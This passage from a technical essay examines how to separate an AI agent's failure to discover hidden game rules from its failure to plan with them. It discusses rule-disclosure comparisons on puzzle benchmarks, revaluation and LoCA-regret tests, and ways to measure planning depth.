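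Banwait also attributes 72% of the points lost in the first run to misperception. The agent lost that share on levels it never finished, and misperception is Banwait's interpretation of the agent's records. The agent typically restated its goal eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it solved. It could equally have perceived the scene correctly but failed to infer the goal.

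The tests on 23 other games also suggest that action counts measure rule discovery, since an agent that sees the grid perfectly still has to act to learn what it controls and what its actions do. Sarbloh's code recovered every grid cell in all 23 games, but from a single frame it identified the object under the player's control in only 6 of the 14 keyboard games. It fully predicted the effects of the actions in only one game out of 16.

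Han and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed one part of the harness at a time. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose as they added each feature to those above it.

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Pictures in place of text grids | 47.32 |
| Higher action and time limits | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
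| Stored frames that the model can reopen and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 |

When Han and colleagues put text grids back into the finished harness, the score was comparable and the agent used only slightly more actions. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently read the grids well enough when it had a good memory for past frames. The official harness had scored 13.33 with text grids, which suggests that pictures are the most important feature, but that run accessed the model in a different way, so the comparison with the first row isn't exact. Text also leaves less of the model's limited context for reasoning, since a grid needs about 4,000 tokens and a picture about 308.

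The largest gain after the switch to pictures came from the stored frames, which help with both memory and perception. In one case, the agent reopened four earlier frames to reconstruct a map after the board reset. In another, it enlarged three small blocks to see which way they faced. Perception matters to some extent, because when Han and colleagues rendered the games in three dimensions, the score fell to 84.12 and the agent needed more than twice as many actions.

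The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University that lets a model analyse past frames with code. The score rose from 0 to 97.1% in a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 in another game. The foundation infers, contrary to Banwait, that neither perception nor the format of the frames was the limiting factor. Like Banwait's conclusion, this goes too far, because code can do some of the perceiving. These experiments don't show how much of the difficulty is perception, which probably depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been unable to use a grid that GPT-5.6 Sol could read.

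### Longer runs and simpler rules

*UltraHorizon* (2025) also hides the rules, which language models must uncover in three environments through long series of experiments. Standard runs average more than 60 tool calls and 35,000 tokens, and the longest setting averages more than 400 calls and 200,000 tokens. People scored higher than the models of the time, which often kept an early assumption after evidence contradicted it. The benchmark controls how long a run lasts, but not how far ahead an agent must plan. An agent might need 400 calls because it has to run many experiments, even if it can choose each one by looking one step ahead.

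*OdysseyArena* (2026) covers four kinds of hidden regularity, including logical rules that determine which lights an agent can switch on and patterns in a simulated market. Its standard version has 120 tasks, and a harder version tests whether agents remain consistent over more than 200 steps. That step count again measures episode length. In the lights puzzle, an evaluator who knows the rules could find each task's shortest solution and select tasks by its length, but how far ahead an agent must plan would still depend on how it judges unfinished positions.

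The Game of Hidden Rules, which researchers introduced in 2022 to compare learning algorithms, gives evaluators much finer control over what the agent has to discover. The player clears a six-by-six board by moving coloured shapes into four buckets at its corners. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece, and the player learns at once whether a move was allowed. Experimenters write the rules in a special language that lets them change one feature at a time. For example, the correct bucket may depend on a piece's colour, on its position or on the previous move. They can count the mistakes a learner makes before it masters each rule.

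An agent that knows the rule can usually clear the board by making any move that is currently allowed, so it needs to plan only about one move ahead. An agent that fails is therefore much more likely to have failed to discover the rule than to have planned badly. For the same reason, the game is unsuitable for measuring how far ahead an agent can plan, unless an evaluator adds rules that let an allowed move block a later one.

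## Can failing to find the rules be told apart from failing to plan with them?

An evaluator who knows a game's rules can run a rule-disclosure comparison, in which the same agent plays the same tasks with and without a statement of the rules. If the agent wins only with the statement, it could plan well enough for those tasks but had failed to find the rules. If it loses either way, it has some other weakness, which may be poor planning.

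### Setting up the comparison

The model, the harness, the tasks and the limits on actions, time and reasoning should stay the same. The agent's tools matter too, because an agent that can run code may write a search program once it knows the rules, and the comparison would then measure the program's planning. In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this effect can be large in puzzles with hidden rules. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.6 in their own harness and 68.1 in one that let it run code. When they withheld credit from the first level whose winning moves came from code, and from every level after it, the second score fell to 4.4.

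The statement should contain all the rules and no advice. In the corridor from the first section, "the key opens the door" and "reaching cell 7 earns a point" are rules. "Fetch the key before the coin" is advice, because it gives the agent part of the plan. "An agent that takes the coin can no longer reach the goal" is harder to classify, but the evaluator should leave it out too. It follows from the rules and the ten-action limit, and working that out is what a planning test should measure. To check that nothing is missing, the evaluator could have someone program the game from the statement alone and compare the result with the original.

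Extra text can also change an agent's play without revealing any rules, for example by reminding it to save actions. A third condition, which gives the agent general advice of the same length, shows how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

A large improvement from being given the rules reflects more than rule discovery, because the agent also saves the actions, time and lives it would have used on experiments. A small improvement is even harder to interpret. An agent that scores 95% both with and without the rules probably found them by itself, whereas one that scores 10% both times may have found nothing and been unable to use the rules when given them.

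### Two benchmarks where the rules made a large difference

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games in which the player sees only a short string of text, usually on one line, so there is little to misperceive. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player has to discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the length of a bridge. Many games have a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up a level's limited steps. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt.

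Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them. The rules it was given described how the game worked and how to win, but left out strategies and sequences of moves. With the rules, Gemini almost stopped using the sandbox. In the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, compared with two when it had to find the rules.

Most models played each game only once, and Battleday and colleagues counted a game as won if any of Gemini's runs succeeded. Neither this nor the lack of a control text is likely to explain a difference of 51 games. But they gave the rules to only one model, and it was not the strongest. Opus 5 won 50 games without being given the rules, so the rules could have helped it win at most 20 more.

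They conclude that finding the rules is a primary challenge of their games. The same result shows that the games require little planning that Gemini can't do. With the rules supplied, a model that could look much further ahead than Gemini would have only one more game to win, so DiG-bench couldn't distinguish the two models.

Witness, the set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved less than on ARC-AGI-3, gives a similar result for strong models. The agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. A text version of the board gives the exact position of every symbol. For each of eight games, Ning and colleagues wrote a card describing the win condition, the mechanics and the effect of each action. They also wrote a control text of the same length, with the effects of the actions and general advice about experimenting. Each model played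 the first five levels of every game five times under each condition, with its separate reasoning mode switched off.

Scores use ARC-AGI-3's action-efficiency formula. Opus 5 scored 59.9 with no extra text, 63.6 with the control text and 97.8 with the rules. With the rules, it completed all five levels in every run. GPT-6 Astra's score also rose to nearly 100 with the rules. The people who set the baseline had to discover the rules, so the formula favours agents that are given them. Level completion is therefore clearer evidence than the score.

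Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 8.0 without extra text, 9.1 with the control text and 10.1 with the rules. It may have planned badly, misunderstood the rule card or failed to apply the rules to the board. Its reasoning setting may also have affected its scores. On a separate set of games without rule cards, the model scored 6.4 with reasoning at the highest setting and 2.1 with reasoning off.

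Ning and colleagues then trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on 22 other games with hidden rules. After ten rounds of training, it scored 15.9 without the rules and 47.7 with them. The training made the card far more useful, although the card's text was the same. How much a model improves when given the rules therefore depends on its ability to use them as well as its inability to find them. The 47.7 may be too low, because the trained model produced no plan in 57% of its turns. It tended to run out of tokens while reasoning about the rules, and the harness then made a random move.

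### Knowing the rules and still losing

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from disclosing the rules. The benchmark has 114 levels in six puzzle games, which the agent plays by clicking and dragging on a screen. Each objective consists of up to ten levels of one game at one difficulty, and the agent has an hour to complete them in order. One person completed all 16 objectives. GPT-6 Astra completed 15, all without a rule card.

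For the disclosure test, Zhang and colleagues quizzed an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rules five times per session and kept its answers out of the conversation in which it was playing. Without the card, it stated 14% of the rules correctly in the first quiz and 43% in the last. With the card, it stated 77% correctly in the first and 88% in the last. The card raised the share of levels it completed only from 50% to 60%. When a program handled the menus and moved the agent on to each new level, the card raised completion from 62.5% to 65.4%.

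In 16 sessions, the model stated every rule correctly in the last quiz, but in seven of them it still left levels unsolved. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models, the card raised completion by about nine percentage points on average across six objectives, though the effect varied widely between objectives.

| Study | Benchmark and model | Measure | No extra text | Control text | Rules |
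|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleday and colleagues | DiG-bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Games won | 18 of 70 | – | 69 of 70 |
| Ning and colleagues | Witness, Opus 5 | Efficiency score, levels 1–5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Ning and colleagues | Witness, GPT-6 Astra | Same | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Ning and colleagues | Witness, Qwen3.8-27B | Same | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Ning and colleagues | Witness, Qwen3.8-27B after training | Same | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
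| Zhang and colleagues | LongPuzzleBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | Levels completed | 50% | – | 60% |

### Why the results differ

Each of these disclosure tests used different models, so some of the difference between benchmarks may come from the models. That effect can be large. In Witness, the same cards on the same games raised Opus 5's score by about 38 points and Qwen's by two.

LongPuzzleBench also hid the rules less thoroughly. Its games displayed instructions on the screen, and some, such as the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, are familiar types. GPT-5.6 Sol learned many of the rules during play, which left less for the card to add. The model also had to read screenshots and click accurately, so some of its failures even with the card may have nothing to do with planning.

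The tasks probably differ in required depth as well, although none of the three studies measured it. The first five levels of a Witness game have small grids and introduce the rules. In several LongPuzzleBench games, a legal move can use up space that the agent will need later. In Maze Paint, where the player slides a ball to paint every cell, the shortest solutions average 8.8 moves at the easiest difficulty and 21.7 at the hardest, although solution length is not the same as required depth.

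Witness could provide a better test of planning. Its private games have 20 levels each, and from level 6 onwards the grids are larger and the difficulty shifts towards planning. But Ning and colleagues tested the rule cards only on the first five levels of other games, so the near-perfect scores don't show how Opus 5 would plan on the larger grids. Results without the cards don't show this either, because a run ends at the first unsolved level and even the best models completed fewer than five levels on average. An evaluator could give the agent the rules and start it at level 6.

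The rankings suggest that telling the two failures apart would be worthwhile. Without the rules, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on the first five levels of the private games, but Astra finished 10 of the 85 games and Opus 5 finished only two. Astra may be the better planner on large boards, or it may have understood a few games more completely.

### What agents do on a lost board

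Zhang and colleagues ran further experiments to find out why agents lose. Most involved Bolt Unscrew, in which the player moves screws between holes until every board comes loose. A screw that moves without freeing a board fills one of the few free holes. Once no free hole is left, the level is lost, but the game shows no message and only rejects further moves. The researchers could use a program to confirm that a position was a dead end, and they could restore any earlier position exactly.

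In the first hard level, the agent and a known solution both removed four boards in three moves and had two free holes left. The solution's next move freed three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled both holes and lost with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It did this in 10 of 12 retries.

When one free hole was left, 55 of 73 moves filled it without freeing a board and ended the level. Some of those positions may already have been unsolvable. But 15 of 17 first moves did the same in levels that start with a single free hole, where a solution certainly existed.

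Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge moves by visible progress and neglect the options that remain afterwards. The fatal moves fit this description, but they are weak evidence about planning depth, because one step of lookahead is enough to see that a move fills the last hole. In 28 of the 55 cases, the agent had predicted that its move would free a board, so it was wrong about the immediate result, possibly because it misread which screws held which boards.

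The agents may also rate positions poorly. An agent that counted free holes would need less lookahead to avoid trouble. GPT-6 Astra may have done so well in Nut and Bolt, where the player sorts coloured nuts into stacks, because progress is easy to see. On the hardest level, it changed the stacks 65 times, while the human player changed them 431 times and restarted 17 times. The human did better on the hard levels of Bolt Unscrew.

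The researchers also placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 positions that were already lost and gave it five minutes to continue. Without help, it restarted the level in eight. In two-thirds of the runs, it attributed the failure to its own clicking and tried other targets. When a message said that the level could no longer be completed by normal play, it restarted in 23 of the 24. Also naming the restart button made no difference. It never restarted in 12 positions that were still solvable, so the message didn't merely make it restart more readily. But in Nut and Bolt, none of the three models restarted under any condition.

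Recognising a lost position is a different skill from avoiding one. Across the two conditions with a message, 45 runs returned to a playable board, and 34 of them ran into another dead end, typically about two minutes later. In 29 of those 34 runs, the agent had first made visible progress.

Another test checked whether agents repeat a failed plan because they forget it. After each of 24 failures, GPT-5.6 Sol tried the level again with its history erased, with the full history, or with its own summary. It reached the same dead end in 79% of these retries, and having the full history didn't make this less likely. In all 24 summaries, it blamed clicking or missing observations. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan.

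No run completed the level after a dead end or in the memory test, but the five-minute limit makes this hard to interpret. The longest continuation from the 24 lost positions had only 24 actions. The known solution for the first hard level takes 16 moves, which is normally 32 clicks because each move needs one click to select a screw and another to place it, so even an agent with a perfect plan might have run out of time. The repeated dead ends are better evidence, because the agent reached them well before the limit.

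Ignorance of the rules could also explain these results, because the agents didn't have the rule card in the dead-end and memory tests. An agent that never mentions free holes may not have realised that it must save them. A stronger test would combine the rule card, the message and the full history. If the agent still filled the last hole, neither ignorance of the rules nor forgetting would explain the mistake well.

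*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that had learned a rule from play. Agents repeatedly play each of its 20 text games, which have new or counterintuitive rules. In Haunted Inn, an agent learned how to assign guests to safe rooms but used up the rooms in a way that left a later guest without a safe one. The agent clearly knew something about room safety, so this looks more like a planning failure than many of the losses in Bolt Unscrew do. However, one case can't show how common such failures are, and the agent may not have known which guests would arrive later.

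### Varying the rules and the required depth together

Comparing how agents perform with and without access to the rules reveals little about planning depth if all the tasks require the same amount of lookahead. An evaluator can solve this by making the comparison on each of several tasks that require different amounts of lookahead.

The tasks should differ in depth but use the same rules. In the corridor, the evaluator can move the key from cell 1 to the starting cell and reduce the action limit from ten to six. The solution becomes pick up, right, open, right three times. The rules about keys and doors stay the same, but the required depth falls from ten to six if positions where lookahead stops are valued at zero. A third version that needs only one step of lookahead would show how often the agent fails because it misreads the board or chooses the wrong control.

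With such tight action limits, an agent that doesn't know the rules has no actions to spare for experiments. Both groups should therefore practise first in a separate corridor with the same rules. Otherwise the test would mainly measure whether the limit allows enough actions to explore.

The table gives invented results for four imaginary agents. The last two columns show each agent's success rate without the rules divided by its success rate with them.

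| Invented agent | Depth 6: hidden | Depth 6: stated | Depth 10: hidden | Depth 10: stated | Ratio at depth 6 | Ratio at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 95% | 36% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 90% | 100% | 27% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 45% | 90% | 25% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| D | 32% | 80% | 8% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Agent A plans well at depths 6 and 10 but often fails to find the rules. Agent B usually finds the rules but can't plan at depth 10. B would look like an excellent planner if tested only at depth 6, and the two agents would look similar if tested at depth 10 without being given the rules.

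In this design, an interaction means that the effect of disclosure changes with depth. Evaluators should compare success with and without disclosure as a ratio as well as a difference in percentage points. Agent D fails to find the rules equally often at depths 6 and 10, but disclosure raises its success by 48 points at depth 6 and only 12 at depth 10, because at depth 10 it usually fails even when given the rules. The difference alone might wrongly suggest that finding the rules is less of a problem in deeper tasks.

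To see why the ratio stays constant, suppose an agent finds all the rules with probability $q$ and otherwise fails. If $S_k$ is its success rate at depth $k$ with the rules stated, and finding the rules doesn't affect how well it plans, its success rate with hidden rules is

$$H_k = q\,S_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{H_k}{S_k} = q.$$

The ratio is then the same at every depth, as it is for A, B and D.

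Agent C's ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.31. We would expect this if C had learned the rules only approximately and predicted each step correctly with probability about 0.89, since $0.89^6$ is 0.50 and $0.89^{10}$ is 0.31. C plans well when it has the exact rules, but its errors accumulate when it relies on its own version of them. An evaluator could check this explanation by asking C to predict the results of single actions.

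Low success rates make the ratio imprecise. If each of D's figures came from 100 separate runs, a 95% confidence interval for its ratio at depth 10 would extend from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The evaluator would need many more runs, or depths at which the agent succeeds more often, to tell a constant ratio from a falling one.

### Is being told a rule the same as learning it?

One objection to all these tests is that an agent may use a rule from a prompt differently from one it has discovered. It may overlook or misunderstand the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, still got 23% of the rules wrong in its first quiz with the card. An agent that discovers a rule also experiences the rule's effects, which can help it judge positions better.

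Disclosure can also make an agent look better at planning than it would with rules it had discovered itself. A rule in the prompt is correct, and the agent may treat it as certain. In another Learn2Play game, where players combine ingredients to make gems, an agent wrote itself a rule after one failure that excluded many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent that doubts its rules may also sensibly prefer a short plan. Disclosure therefore tests whether an agent can plan with reliable rules, and the same agent may plan differently when it relies on its own guesses.

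The evaluator can measure this difference by adding a group of agents that would practise until they answered every quiz question correctly, then play new layouts without a card. Half of the games in Learn2Play Bench suit this test because characters, objects or layouts change between attempts while the rules stay the same. The group with the card should practise equally, and the comparison should include only games in which the learning group passed the quiz. If both groups succeed equally often at every depth, giving agents the rules is a fair substitute for having them discover the rules in those games. If the learning group does worse only at greater depths, it may know the rules well enough to state them but not to use them in long plans.

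Many reinforcement-learning agents can't read a rule card. If the agent searches with a learned model, the evaluator can replace that model with the true rules, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero. The evaluator should keep the search budget and value function the same, although the old value function may suit the learned model better than the true rules. An agent that maps observations straight to actions has no separate model to replace. The evaluator could train it further under the hidden rule, but this would change its habits as well as its knowledge of the rule.

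## What does changing the reward or the goal reveal?

A revaluation test shows how an agent uses a new fact that it discovers rather than being told. After training, the evaluator changes a reward or a transition, lets the agent experience the change in one place only, and then observes its choices elsewhere. An agent that plans with a model can use the new fact everywhere at once, while an agent that has stored a value for every state has to relearn those values through further experience.

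Suppose an agent has learned the ten actions that solve the corridor with the key and the coin. The evaluator lowers the goal's reward from 1 point to 0.05 and repeatedly starts the agent in cell 6, holding the key, with the door open and one action left. The agent soon learns that the goal now gives less reward than the coin, which still gives 0.1. The evaluator then returns it to cell 3 with all ten actions left. A planner goes straight up to the coin, whereas an agent that relies on habit turns left to fetch the key.

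### Three learners and two kinds of change

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a simple version of this test for people. Participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, with a different reward at the end of each sequence. They then see each sequence from the second stimulus onward, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening stimuli, which they haven't seen since the change.

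In a version where the stimuli are rooms, the left route runs from L1 through L2 to L3, which gives 10 points, and the right route runs from R1 through R2 to R3, which gives 1. After a reward swap, L3 gives 1 point and R3 gives 10. After a transition swap, L2 leads to R3 and R2 leads to L3, but L3 is still worth 10 points and R3 is still worth 1. Both swaps make R1 the better first room.

A model-free learner stores only a value for each room. When it moves from room $s$ to room $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it adjusts the value of the room it has left:

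$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. In the second phase it never starts in L1 or R1, so their values stay at 10 and 1 (ignoring discounting), and it wrongly chooses L1 after both swaps.

A planner stores which room follows which and the reward in each, and adds up the rewards when it has to choose. It picks R1 after both swaps. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) explain in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* that computing values from scratch takes more work than looking up stored ones but makes choices more flexible.

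The successor representation is a compromise between the two. For each state, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other state later, with later visits discounted. It separately stores the immediate reward $w$ of each state, and multiplies the two to get a value:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, w(s').$$

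Starting from L1, this learner predicts one visit each to L1, L2 and L3. After the reward swap, it changes $w$ for L3 from 10 to 1 and for R3 from 1 to 10, so it correctly chooses R1. After the transition swap, it learns that L2 leads to R3. But it updates its predicted visits from L1 only when it starts there, so it still predicts a visit to L3 and chooses L1.

| Learner | Values of L1 and R1 after the reward swap | Values of L1 and R1 after the transition swap |
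|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right choice) | 10 and 1 (wrong choice) |
| Planner | 1 and 10 (right choice) | 1 and 10 (right choice) |

Changing the reward alone can't distinguish a planner from a successor-representation learner, which doesn't search when it chooses an action. To tell them apart, the evaluator also needs to change a transition.

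Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in mazes based on Tolman's rodent experiments. In one simulation, the agent explored a maze without reward and was then repeatedly placed at a location with a reward. The successor-representation learner took the shortest path there on its first attempt. In the other simulation, a barrier blocked the usual path, and the agent learned about it only from the neighbouring cell. Back at the start, the successor-representation learner headed for the barrier, whereas a full planner took the detour. A learner with stored values and one step of lookahead failed both tests. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let a failing learner pass.

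Failure after a transition change is still ambiguous, because a planner might be slower to learn transitions than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes such a planner among its simulated learners, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. An evaluator can check this by having the agent choose in L2 or R2, where it experienced the change. If it chooses badly there too, it hasn't learned the new transition.

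The successor representation can also fail when the reward changes, because its expected visits assume that the agent will behave as it did in training. In the maze with the new reward, the agent had explored at random, so it expected some visits to every location. If it had always followed one route, it would have expected few visits to locations off that route, and even a large reward there might not have changed its choice.

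Adapting to a changed reward or goal doesn't prove that the agent searched when it made its choice. Some agents replay remembered or simulated steps between moves and use them to update their stored values, an approach called Dyna. Russek and colleagues note that with enough replay, these values can become as good as a planner's. An evaluator could test the agent immediately after the change and again after a pause. If it passes only after the pause, it probably needed the time for replay.

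### A local change with distant effects

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this logic into a test for reinforcement-learning agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and the test has three phases:

1. The agent trains from many starting positions on task A, where T1 pays 4 points and T2 pays 2, until its behaviour and any learned model have settled.
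2. T1's reward drops to 1, which turns task A into task B. The agent now starts only near T1, in a zone it can't leave without ending the episode.
3. The agent trains on task B from many starting positions. At regular intervals, the researchers pause its learning, start it roughly midway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

The reward changes in only one place, but the best direction changes almost everywhere. If $f_i$ is the fraction of runs that reach T2 in test $i$, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests, then

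$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose the researchers test an agent every 1,000 steps, and it reaches T2 in none of the runs at the first test, half at the second and all at the third. Its regret is $1{,}000 + 500 = 1{,}500$ steps. An agent that used the new reward to correct its choices everywhere during phase 2 has a regret of zero.

The table gives results, in thousands of training steps, for a small grid and for Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The third column shows the regret when the agent learned task B from scratch.

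| Learner | Environment | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | Grid | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | Grid | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Planner that updates one value per step | Grid | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Planner that recalculates all values | Grid | 7.29 | 0 |
| Sarsa | Mountain Car | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| MuZero, best setting | Mountain Car | 15.21 | 2.24 |

The full planner's LoCA regret stayed at zero when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly, or added an irrelevant variable that made the state space five times larger. Both changes greatly increased its regret when learning from scratch. The test can therefore identify planning even in a slow learner, which an ordinary learning curve can't do.

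In one comparison of models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead in a single jump, the five-step model learned fastest from scratch but had a LoCA regret of 34.77, compared with 1.68 for the one-step model. A prediction five steps ahead depends on the actions in between, and the model had learned predictions based on actions that suited task A. How far ahead a model predicts is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can replan.

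Learning from scratch, MuZero took slightly longer than Sarsa to learn Mountain Car, but it adapted to the local change much faster. Its score still did not reach zero, and doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference. Reaching an end point in this task takes 80 to 120 steps, and each simulation adds only one position to the search, so 50 simulations couldn't look that far ahead. MuZero therefore had to rely on stored values, many of which probably still reflected the old reward.

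### Why agents with a model still failed

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argue that the size of the LoCA regret means little once it is above zero. In phase 3, the agent gathers new experience everywhere, so even a model-free learner can adapt. How quickly it adapts also depends on how it explores and represents states.

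Their version therefore gives only a pass or a fail. An agent passes if its average return approaches the best possible in both phases. In phase 2, it trains only near T1, but the researchers test it from everywhere. An agent that does well in phase 1 but not in phase 2 fails. If it never masters task A, the test is inconclusive. A similar problem arose in the original study, where PlaNet, an agent that searches through a learned model, couldn't solve Mountain Car at all.

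Wan and colleagues first compared three simple planners that learned task A about equally well. Only the one that kept recalculating values for random states passed. Another recalculated only its current state's value, so in phase 2 it never corrected the values outside the zone. The third used a two-step model that was still based on the old behaviour. These two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, whereas Sarsa kept going to T1 and earned 1 point. A higher return after the change therefore doesn't always indicate better planning.

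They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, with only images as input, on a simulated two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both failed in phase 2. Each learned from a store of past experience that still contained the old reward, and DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate the reward for T1. When the researchers cleared the store at the start of each phase, the model learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

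These agents could have failed even if they were able to plan. PlaNet searches for good action sequences before it acts, but even a perfect search would lead it to the wrong target if its model predicted the wrong rewards. Inspecting the model's predictions, as Wan and colleagues did, helps show whether the search was too shallow or the model didn't reflect the change.

They also showed that a learned approximation can pass the test. A modified version of Dyna with a linear model adapted in Mountain Car, even when they added randomness to the task. Its features were sparse, so updating its predictions for one state had little effect on those for others. A version with neural networks did worse, even at its best settings, because its model lost its predictions of distant rewards or kept outdated ones.

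MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, so these results don't show how current agents would perform. The same failures are still worth checking for in newer agents, especially those that keep learning while they act.

### A goal that arrives after exploration

An evaluator can also withhold the goal until the agent has finished exploring. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which does this in 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari or board games, and others simulate processes such as plant growth. The agent explores without any reward, can reset the world at any time, and decides when to start the test. It is told the type of test in advance, but not the specific question.

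Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 problems:

- **Prediction:** the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** one rule changes during play, and the agent has to identify when.
- **Planning:** the agent sees a target pattern for part of the grid and has to produce it without resetting.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5% overall. In a later check under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%, compared with 90.2% for people. Claude scored 44.2% on prediction, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning.

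The human figure uses the 80th-percentile score among the 20 people who attempted each problem, which the researchers chose to represent an engaged participant. Each attempt in the planning tests scores 0 or 1, so a problem counts as solved even if only about five of the 20 people solved it. The models had one attempt per problem, so the comparison favours people.

Opus 4.6 is also far behind the current frontier on ARC-AGI-3. Its AutumnBench result shows that the benchmark wasn't saturated at the time, but later models may do much better.

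An agent that does well on the planning score can't be relying on a habit practised for that particular target, because it explored without reward and without knowing the target. It has to apply what it learned to a new goal, unless it already knows a similar game or reaches the target by luck.

Luck plays a large part in solving these planning problems. A random agent reached the target within 1,000 steps in 39.9% of attempts on average, and always succeeded in nine of the 43 worlds. Opus 4.6 solved 24 of the 43 problems, while random play would solve about 17 on average. Opus 4.6 may have needed far fewer steps than random play, but a score of 0 or 1 doesn't capture that. In 13 worlds, random play never reached the target, so success there is much stronger evidence of planning.

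The score also depends on how well the agent explores. On average, people triggered 92.5% of the rules in a world's program at least once, compared with 69% to 83% for the five original models. Four of those models scored significantly higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. People also reset every world at least once and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as if to test a hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 worlds.

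An evaluator could use the prediction score to check whether an agent had learned the rules, but one question per world is too little evidence. The agent has a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly, and the question may involve a different rule from the one the plan requires. The agent can also keep learning during the planning test, because it sees the result of every action. Testing the agent on the same planning problems with and without telling it the rules would better separate its ability to learn the rules from its ability to plan.

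Warrier and colleagues gave a search program the true rules, but it still did worse than people in all three kinds of test. In the planning tests, they limited its search to a depth and breadth of ten, which explains part of its disadvantage. In the 26 worlds without randomness, a more thorough search could find the shortest solution to each problem. Grouping the problems by the length of that solution would show whether agents fail more often on problems that need longer plans.

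### Adapting without search

Training can also teach an agent how to respond to a change. An agent with memory that trains on thousands of tasks in which the best target moves may learn to recognise the first sign that the target has moved and switch to a suitable habit. It would then pass a revaluation test of the same kind without any explicit search.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial example. Its agent combines two recurrent networks and has no search program. The agent learned to navigate a grid with two possible goals, where a cue indicated one goal much more often than the other. After training, it could reach the rarer goal from any starting position when the cue changed. When the researchers disabled one of the networks, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal.

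This agent had practised reaching both goals, so it could respond to the cue immediately without planning at the moment of choice. In another experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents on some goal locations and then introduced others. The agents needed further attempts to find the shortest path to a new goal. An evaluator should therefore use goals or changes that were absent from training. Even with such a test, only a study of the network's activations could reveal whether it plans internally, without a separate search program.

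### Turning distance into depth

A test with one local change shows whether new information affects choices far from the change, but not how many steps ahead the agent looked. In the three-room test, for example, one step is enough. The model-free learner updates the value of L2 in the second phase, so looking one step ahead from L1 would reveal that the left route has become worse.

The evaluator can measure planning depth by lengthening both routes and varying where retraining begins. Suppose each route has 11 rooms and the agent can only move forward. After the initial training, the evaluator swaps the final rewards and lets the agent practise only from a room $d$ steps beyond the opening choice. The agent then returns to the opening choice.

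An agent that looks $k$ steps ahead uses its stored value for the room where lookahead stops. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, that value predates the change and the agent chooses the old route. If $k$ is at least $d$, the lookahead reaches a room with an updated value and the agent chooses the new route. The agent's decision depth is therefore the greatest distance at which it still chooses correctly, as long as it hasn't updated the earlier rooms' values by replay. The table also includes a transition swap between the last two rooms.

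| Learner | $d = 1$ | $d = 3$ | $d = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stored values and one step of lookahead | Passes | Fails | Fails |
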